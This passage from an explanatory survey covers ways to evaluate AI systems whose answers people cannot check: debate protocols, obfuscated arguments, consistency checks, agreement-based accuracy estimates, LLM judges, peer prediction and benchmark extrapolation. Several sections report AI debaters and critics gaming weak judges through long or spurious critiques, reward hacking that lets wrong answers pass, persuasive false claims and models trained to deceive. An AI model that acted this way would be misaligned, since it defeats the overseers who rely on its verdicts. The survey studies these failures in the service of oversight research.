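Another limitation is that the formula uses only the difference β − α − δ. If β and α rose by one unit for every model, all the predicted probabilities would stay the same. A ranking made in 2027 could therefore look the same as one made in 2026 even if every model had become much better at mathematics, or much worse. To detect such a change, examiners would have to keep unchanged copies of earlier systems, called *frozen snapshots*, in the pool. They could then see whether a new model's answers survived more often than an old one's, but not whether this was because it made fewer errors or because its errors were harder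 to find. Rerunning old answers against stronger critics, as Marro and colleagues suggest, would expose some of the errors that earlier critics missed.

The experiment also could not test the situation the method is meant for. The sample questions are like those in university courses, such as calculating the genus of a given curve, and the human adjudicators could understand the disputes. They could also consult language models. It remains unknown whether people would rule as well on disputes about research they don't understand.

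### How one disputed step can decide a long argument

The idea of judging strong systems through their disagreements is older than this benchmark. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They intended it more for training AI systems than for testing them, and most research on debate still focuses more on training.

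A simple case shows why the judge can be so much weaker. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a million-step calculation. The first states its result after step 500,000. If the second disagrees, the dispute is about the first half of the calculation, and otherwise it is about the second half. Each round halves the disputed part, so after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by hand.

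In theory, debate greatly reduces the judge's work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of *s* logical operations can compute an answer, there is a debate in which the judge reads at most log *s* + 3 bits. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. Debate can settle essentially the same very large class of problems as the interactive proofs described earlier.

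The original theory assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) replaced this assumption for a narrower class of problems. In its protocols, the debater with the right answer does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the solution is. For instance, people could give feedback on a whole contract after reading a small, fixed number of its sentences. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and a system may be unable to do that for a result it didn't reach through such steps.

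### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters could avoid writing everything out by breaking a claim into a few smaller claims, arguing about only one of them, and then breaking that one up the same way. But this lets a dishonest debater make an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

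*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with factoring. Suppose a huge number is the product of two primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. If the honest debater challenges one range, the dishonest one divides it into smaller ranges, and so on. The honest debater can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but not to find its factors. To win, the honest debater must keep choosing the range that contains a factor, which is as hard as factoring the number. Almost none of the small ranges contain a factor, so no single claim looks wrong.

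In this example the honest debater could break the rules and show the judge the test result. Often no such test exists, and the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which is also what a dishonest debater would say about a sound argument. Flawed arguments of this kind came up in Barnes's experiments without anyone planning them.

Brown-Cohen and Irving's group responded by designing *prover-estimator debate*, in which the critic no longer has to find the mistake. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim up in the next round. People judge the last small claim.

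Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the estimate will be off by only 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

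Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest prover cannot profit on average from a wrong answer, even if it uses obfuscated arguments. For an honest prover to win, two more things must hold. It must be able to answer all of the smaller questions correctly, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision of July 2026 corrects this.)

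For example, suppose we accept that a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Changing the conclusion would require overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof is much less stable. If it has 100 steps and all of them are needed, a single false step invalidates it, so ρ is 100.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Its guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. The defender breaks its claim into parts, and the challenger may either object that the argument is too sensitive or pick one part at random to examine. In an example much like the drug studies, the defender says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim, when in fact no majority does. At least a quarter of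 the papers it cites must then fail to support the claim, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of finding one. Ten independent picks raise that chance to at least 94%. If the defender relies on 50 papers out of 99, however, a single bad paper changes the result, and the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol therefore lets the challenger win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

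Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using verdicts without assuming anything about how they relate to each other. An examiner who uses these protocols must therefore accept that some correct answers will lose because the arguments for them are too delicate. Mathematical proofs are the obvious case, and Lean is a better option for them. The protocols should be more useful in fields such as medicine, where many imperfect pieces of evidence support a conclusion and nobody can write a formal proof.

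### What happens with real judges

These theorems assume that the human verdict at the end of a debate is correct. Experiments can test how often real judges get it right, though the judge usually reads the whole debate and decides which answer is correct, rather than ruling on one small claim.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the debate experiments, they then read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. For comparison, another group discussed the question with a single copy that argued for one of the answers, whether or not it was true. The researchers also gave the debates to several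 weaker models.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, one-sided advice | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The two improvements for people were statistically significant, as were the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma. So debate seems to help people, but single judges still chose the wrong answer more than 40% of the time. They also started almost nine points below chance, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people with mistaken beliefs, so random guessing would have raised their accuracy by that much. An exam marked this unreliably would need a great many questions to distinguish two similar systems.

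The same study tested panels of models that discussed a debate before giving their verdicts. When all three judges were copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, where 11% of minority judges with a right answer gave it up and 28% of those with a wrong answer corrected it. This supports Marro and colleagues' choice to have different models vote separately.

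*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain why the results for model judges vary so much. In its experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker judge gave the verdict. Adding the critic clearly improved the verdicts for three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two, in which the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

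Very weak judges may do better if the systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened those of two stronger judges. The comparison across judges used only one pair of models. Cooperation also leaves no opponent with a reason to look for errors, so a mistake that both models make is likely to go unchallenged.

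### Truth or persuasion?

A debater is rewarded for convincing the judge. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, this rewards being right. Otherwise it rewards skill in persuasion, which may improve as fast as the ability the examiner wants to measure.

AI systems are already very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics and prepare in advance. Listeners rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters moved these ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more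 than the debaters did.

The advantage came mainly from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners could barely tell who was misleading them. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their impression that the other side had lied or made things up.

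This was not a test of debate, because each listener heard only one side and political positions mostly have no correct answer to compare the verdict with. An opponent might have exposed the false claims. But the AI systems made an average of 37 claims per conversation, and an opponent given equal space may be unable to refute that many.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they trained models through debate. One model solved mathematics problems, a second copy criticised the solutions, and a weaker, unchanging model acted as judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words. They think that training debaters without such restrictions will probably teach them to exploit the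 judge.

With the limit in place, debate worked better than training without a critic. Without one, the model soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training with an answer key. The gain at the peak is small, but the greater stability matters more where there is no answer key, because nobody would know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues also mention a similar experiment by another group in which the answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

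A judge is harder to fool when the claimed error can be checked without trusting either side. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can run it on that input, but if the critic calls a proof "unconvincing", the judge must rely on the two sides' arguments. Examiners can therefore require evidence of error that a person or a program can test, and limit how much each side may write. Some real errors will then go unpunished because the critic cannot reduce them to evidence that simple.

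Elasky and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. An examiner could also have strong systems defend answers known to be wrong and attack answers known to be right. The share of attempts that fool the judge would show how far the verdicts depend on persuasion. The examiner could measure this only on questions that people can already mark, and judges might be easier to fool on questions that people can't.

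## What do consistency and agreement show when there is no answer key?

If a system calls a proof valid on Monday and invalid on Tuesday, we know one of the verdicts is wrong without reading the proof. Examiners can compare a system's answers with each other, or with the answers of other systems, even if no person or machine can judge any single answer. But it is difficult to infer from these comparisons how often the answers are true.

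### Rules that correct answers must obey

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to test systems whose answers people cannot mark. It checks whether a system's answers to related questions follow rules that people can understand and that correct answers must follow. For example, a chess position and its mirror image, with the players' pieces swapped, must have the same value for the player whose turn it is. Similarly, the probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must sum to one. If a system breaks a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check does not show which.

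Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The table shows how often, in tests, its ratings differed for positions that should have had the same value.

| Positions compared | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the engine's recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% |
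| Before and after the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Position and its mirror image, with colours swapped | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The rotated boards were artificial positions without pawns, because pawns can move in only one direction. The other positions came from a database of games. Large failures were rare, but they were real mistakes. In a position from one master-level game, the engine recommended a move that cut its own estimate of the player's winning chances from 68% to zero.

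Giving the engine eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, a tenfold reduction would take roughly 13 to 78 times as much search. The remaining failures are also easier to find by looking for them deliberately than by sampling at random. An algorithm that evolved positions to make the engine contradict itself found up to nine times as many of the largest failures.

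Language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points for 53% of the pairs with GPT-3.5 and 11% with GPT-4. GPT-4 improved much less on a check based on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A. It seriously violated the rule in 59% of cases, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5. In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. That pattern is hard to defend, even though people may disagree about who should get bail.

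Violations also limit how accurate a system can be. If a system contradicts itself on 10% of separate pairs of questions, at least 5% of all its answers are wrong. This limit is too loose to rank most systems. Leela became more consistent as extra search made it stronger, but across engines of different designs, consistency did not necessarily match the usual measures of strength.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

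Passing a consistency check doesn't show that an answer is right. A forecaster who says 50% to every question passes the negation check. A chess engine that reversed the sign of all its ratings would pass the mirror test just as often as before, even though it would now choose bad moves over good ones.

Real forecasters usually try to be right, however, so the more consistent ones might still tend to be the more accurate ones. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with forecasters based on eight language models. They measured the size of a violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation, and so pays 60 cents for a ticket on each. Only one ticket will pay out a dollar, so the forecaster is certain to lose 20 cents. (The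 researchers used a more complicated betting scheme, but the idea is the same.)

They then compared the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores, which measure forecasting error. A correlation of 1 would mean that consistency predicts accuracy perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict accuracy.

| Check | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
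|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) fits P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) fits P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The negation check, the easiest to explain, pointed the wrong way on one of the two sets. The conditional checks did much better, perhaps because they are harder to pass by accident. A forecaster who always says 50% would pass seven of the ten checks but fail the first in the table, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

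These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and the researchers left out any that did worse than always saying 50%. The correlations may also arise because more capable models are better at both forecasting and staying consistent. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten checks combined. Consistency is therefore useful evidence about forecasters of this kind, but it may add little to the evidence from an ordinary exam.

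Consistency also becomes weaker evidence once developers aim for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to fit together. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted checks, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Serious violations of the negation rule fell from 11% to 3%, but serious violations of Bayes' rule rose from 59% to 69%.

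A system could pass every possible consistency check and still be wrong about everything. It could invent a detailed story about the next fifty years and give 100% to every event in the story and 0% to every other event. Its forecasts would obey all the laws of probability. To test long-range forecasts, Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions about events that are due to be settled in 2028. The results will give examiners some evidence of whether the forecasters that were more consistent in 2024 were also more accurate.

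### Working out accuracy from agreement

One system can be consistently wrong, but several systems are unlikely to make the same errors by chance. If their errors are independent, an examiner can work out how accurate each system is without knowing any of the answers.

Suppose three systems answer the same yes/no questions, and each system's error rate is the same whether the right answer is yes or no. Let yes be +1 and no be −1. For a system with accuracy *a*, let *c* = 2*a* − 1, so *c* is 1 if the system is always right, 0 if it guesses at random and −1 if it is always wrong.

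The product of two systems' answers to a question is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the average product is:

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) − *a*₁(1 − *a*₂) − (1 − *a*₁)*a*₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1) = *c*₁*c*₂

The examiner can observe this average for each of the three pairs, and then solve for the first system:

*c*₁² = (*c*₁*c*₂)(*c*₁*c*₃) / (*c*₂*c*₃)

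For example, suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that the values of *c* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The examiner doesn't know these values, but sees the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, which gives average products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then *c*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *c*₁ is 0.8 and the first system's accuracy is 90%. With 1,000 questions, this estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for marking against a perfect key. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, for doctors who assess the same patients.

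Agreement alone can't distinguish three good systems from three that are systematically wrong, because −0.8 squared is also 0.64. Three systems that were right on only 10%, 20% and 30% of the questions would agree with each other exactly as often as the three in the example. Asking more questions would not help, because reversing the right answer to every question would turn the good systems into bad ones without changing any answer they gave.

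If the first system is right on either 90% or 10% of questions, we could mark five of them to find out which, and we would be right more than 99% of the time. But we can only mark questions whose answers people can check, and the system might do well on those and still be systematically wrong on harder ones, for instance where the obvious answer is wrong. The assumption that every system does better than chance may also fail on harder questions.

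The formula also fails badly if the errors aren't independent. Suppose the first system is right on 90% of questions, and the other two are identical copies of a system that is right on 70%. The copies always agree, so the average products are 0.32, 0.32 and 1. The formula then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the better system's at 66%.

With a fourth system, the examiner can partly test for this, because six average products must fit only four values of *c*. The test would usually detect two systems that are copies of each other, but not an influence that all four share. If every system follows what its training texts say, with some independent errors, the formula measures how closely each one follows the texts, so where the texts are wrong, the system that repeats their mistakes most faithfully gets the highest estimate.

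### Limits on accuracy from human labels

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, rely on weaker assumptions and so get limits on accuracy instead of exact estimates. They aim to show that a system is more accurate than the average person who labels the data, even though nobody has the true labels.

The first step is to find an upper limit on people's accuracy. If two people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions, so they must agree at least that often. People who agree on only 81% of questions therefore can't be more than 90% accurate on average. In general, the limit is the square root of the average agreement rate. It also holds when people's errors overlap, as long as one person being right never makes another less likely to be right.

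They then find a lower limit for the system's accuracy, which is how often it agrees with the people's combined label. This limit requires a stronger assumption, that when the combined label is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

One test by Xu and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people had labelled each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average person's accuracy could be at most 90.4%, and a 2020 model called SemBERT agreed with the majority label on 91.9% of the pairs. The researchers concluded with 99.99% confidence that the model was better than the average person.

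That figure accounts only for chance in the choice of questions and assumes that the two conditions hold. The researchers checked the conditions on artificial tasks where they knew the answers, such as naming the most common shape in an image, but they could not check them on the sentence task. SemBERT had learned from labels that similar people supplied, so it may well repeat their mistakes, like the system that copied the faulty key in the earlier exam.

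The method is also less useful for ranking systems than for comparing a system with people. A system with a lower limit of 92% isn't necessarily more accurate than one with a lower limit of 90%, because the second may be right more often on questions that people get wrong.

### Systems that make the same mistakes

Language models make the same errors much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more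 accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models often agree even if they have nothing else in common, so the researchers measured how much more the models agreed than would be expected by chance given their accuracies. Across 130 models, this excess agreement was greater among more capable models.

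Mistakes in answer keys could account for some of these shared errors. If a key is wrong, two good models that both give the correct answer will appear to share an error. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so faults in the key account for a larger share of the errors they seem to have in common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a popular test that all 37 models got "wrong", sometimes with the same answer from every model. These results could reflect shared misconceptions or mistakes in the key. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since weak models also share many errors, but they could exaggerate how much shared errors increase with ability.

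Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right on 75% of yes/no questions and erred independently, their majority would be right on more than 98%. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of the legal questions, but without an answer key nobody could have known which model was right.

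Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a model that disagrees with the others may be worse or better than they are.

### When the judge is no better than the system it judges

Many developers now use one language model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues imitated this by using the judge model's own answers as the answer key. Every judge they tried overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had missed.

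Judges that assess free-form answers have a similar bias. In a test by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in the same family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model had scored 41% and Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

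If we know how often a judge errs, we can easily correct its scores with the formulas in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It will give a system that is right half the time a score of 55% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), and a system that is right 90% of the time a score of 83%. An examiner who knows the two error rates can convert these scores back to 50% and 90%. But someone has to measure those rates on answers whose correctness is known, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that they may differ from one model to the next. A correction that works for one system could then distort its comparison with another.

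An examiner can mark a few answers by hand, leave thousands to the judge, and use the hand-marked answers to correct the judge's verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no such correction can reduce the number of hand-marked answers needed by more than half.

An example makes the limit plausible. A standard way of combining a few hand-marked answers with unlimited free verdicts from the judge reduces the number of hand-marked answers needed by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Suppose the system's answers and the judge's verdicts are each right 90% of the time. If the judge errs only by rejecting right answers, *r*² is 0.44. If half its errors are instead acceptances of wrong answers, *r*² is only about 0.20. The verdicts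 then carry little information, because the judge's mistakes are as common as the wrong answers it is supposed to find.

In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that the reduction in hand-marking was even smaller than the theoretical limit. An examiner who would otherwise need 200 hand-marked answers would still need at least 100, so the method doesn't help when people can't mark any. The proof does not apply to a judge that is better at recognising errors than the system is at avoiding them, which debates and formal proofs try to make possible.

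### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* is an attempt to learn more from agreement. Economists developed it to reward honest reports when nobody can check them, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen adapted it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). They ask a weak model to predict what another system will answer, rather than to judge whether an answer is right.

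The weak model, called the *expert*, first estimates how probable the second system's answer is. It then reads the first system's answer and estimates again. The first system's score is:

log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

If reading the first answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is log ½, or about −0.7. The idea is that a system that understands a problem can help predict both the right answer and others' mistakes, while a less informed system can't do the same in return.

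Qiu and colleagues show that honesty is an equilibrium if all the systems have the same beliefs about how their answers are related, meaning that no system can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward, but others may give the same reward. For example, if every system swapped yes and no, and the expert expected this, each answer would be just as useful for predicting the others. The three-system formula has the same ambiguity.

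The experiments were more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. The scores also exposed deceptive models better as those models grew larger relative to the expert, and still worked when they were more than 100 times its size. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and its predictions then differ more depending on whether it reads honest or misleading answers.

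In most of these tests, the deceptive models were instructed to deceive. The researchers also tested a model whose deception had emerged in training, and got similar results. But that model came from the 2024 RLHF study described earlier. The study's set-up was faulty, so the model is a doubtful example of how deception normally arises.

The ambiguity did appear when deceivers were common. In a group of four models with a seven-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceivers scored higher when two or more were. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. The smaller expert's general knowledge may help it recognise what honest answers look like. The theory doesn't require this help, which could disappear on questions far from the expert's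 training data.

When the researchers averaged the scores within each field, the correlation with accuracy also varied, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Correct answers tended to score higher than incorrect ones with an expert of half a billion parameters, but lower with one of seven billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. An examiner who does this has to assume that the same expert will also work on questions that nobody can answer.

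## Can we extrapolate from questions we can still mark?

Even when nobody can write an answer key for the hardest questions, an examiner can compare two systems on easier ones. If a new system beats its predecessor on everything that people can mark, we naturally conclude that it is probably better on the rest too. We often reason this way about people. Most patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, but they take some comfort from her exam results.

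The inference needs a premise, which is that one ability, or several that improve together, produces the answers to both kinds of question. The premise can be partly true. Imagine comparing many pairs of systems, and let *r* be the correlation between their differences on markable questions and their differences on unmarkable ones. If both sets of differences follow a bell curve, the system that leads on markable questions also leads on the others with probability:

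½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

This probability is 50% when *r* is 0, 67% when it is 0.5 and 86% when it is 0.9. A bigger lead raises it. With *r* at 0.5, a lead of two standard deviations makes it 88%. But we can only measure *r* between subjects that people can mark, and hope that it stays about the same for questions that nobody can mark.

### What could break the link

AI systems' abilities may be too uneven for us to extrapolate from the questions we can mark. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that an AI system can combine superhuman performance on some tasks with errors that few people would make. They also think that no single number can measure general intelligence, because equally reasonable ways of weighting the tasks give very different results. A high IQ score may go along with other abilities in humans, but that is no reason to expect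 those abilities in a machine that scores well.

If one system leads on every type of task that people can mark, it ranks first however we weight those types. But it is still doubtful whether that lead extends to tasks people can't mark, because ability can vary a lot even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing the software that runs finished models.

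Training may be a more serious problem than unevenness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Tasks we can mark are therefore not a fair sample of all tasks, because developers can train models on them more easily. A new model could beat its predecessor on every task we can mark and be no better at anything else.

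METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, made a similar point in November 2026 after studying Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated that Anthropic had recently progressed nearly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR warned that the index behind this estimate might overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

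Some evidence supports the premise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks its measurements, reports similar exponential trends in several fields besides software, although the level of ability differed. Manheim also expects skills to carry over from fields where people can check the results to neighbouring fields where they can't. This makes a complete lack of transfer unlikely, but METR could find those trends only in fields where it had some way to mark the work.

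### One scale for systems and questions

Psychologists and school examiners have long used *item response theory* to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions together. Its simplest version, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, has one parameter for each question, its difficulty *b*. A candidate with ability θ answers correctly with probability:

Pr(correct) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ is the same curve as in Marro and colleagues' formula

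| | Question with *b* = 0 | *b* = 2 | *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with θ = 1 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| System with θ = 3 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

The system with the higher θ is more likely to answer any given question correctly, however hard it is. Because the formula gives each system a single number, using it means assuming that we can extrapolate from easy questions to hard ones. We therefore can't use the formula to test that assumption.

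A common scale lets us compare systems that have never taken the same test. Suppose system A scores 73% on an easy test and system B scores 50% on a hard one. A third system, C, takes both and scores 88% and 27%. If we treat each test as one question of fixed difficulty, the easy test puts C one unit above A, and the hard test puts B one unit above C. B is therefore two units above A, and we would expect A to score about 12% on the hard test.

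The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks in this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they first applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is large when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then moves the score a lot. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year, which is enough to take a model from 50% to 63% when α is 1 and to 75% when α is 2. Since only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, the researchers fix one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

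This index has an advantage over a chess rating, which is meaningful only within its pool of players, because its benchmarks don't change. If all new models were worse, their scores on the old benchmarks would fall. But the best models get nearly everything right on the easy benchmarks and weak models get nearly everything wrong on the hard ones, so comparing the best models with weak ones requires models of intermediate ability and benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

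Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model. They found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. They take this as weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different things. If the ranking of models depends on which markable tasks we choose, it might also vary among tasks we can't mark.

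### How hard is a question that no system has solved?

The formula can't predict how a system will do on a question without the question's difficulty, which we estimate from the pattern of successes and failures. If every system fails, we can learn only that the question is hard.

If ten systems with ability 2 attempt a question and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 28% if the question's difficulty is 4, 83% if it is 6, and 98% if it is 8. When all ten do fail, a higher difficulty always fits the result better, so no finite value fits best, and the data can barely separate 6 from 8. But a later system with ability 7 would have a 73% chance of solving the question at difficulty 6 and a 27% chance at difficulty 8.

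Penalising extreme values, as Ho and colleagues do, ensures that the calculation always returns a number. But if every model fails a question, the penalty largely determines that number. Ho and colleagues say their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and scores near zero hardly change with difficulty.

For questions beyond human grasp, we would not have a reliable list of failures, because a system may already have solved a question without anyone recognising the solution.

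### A scale that ran out of tasks

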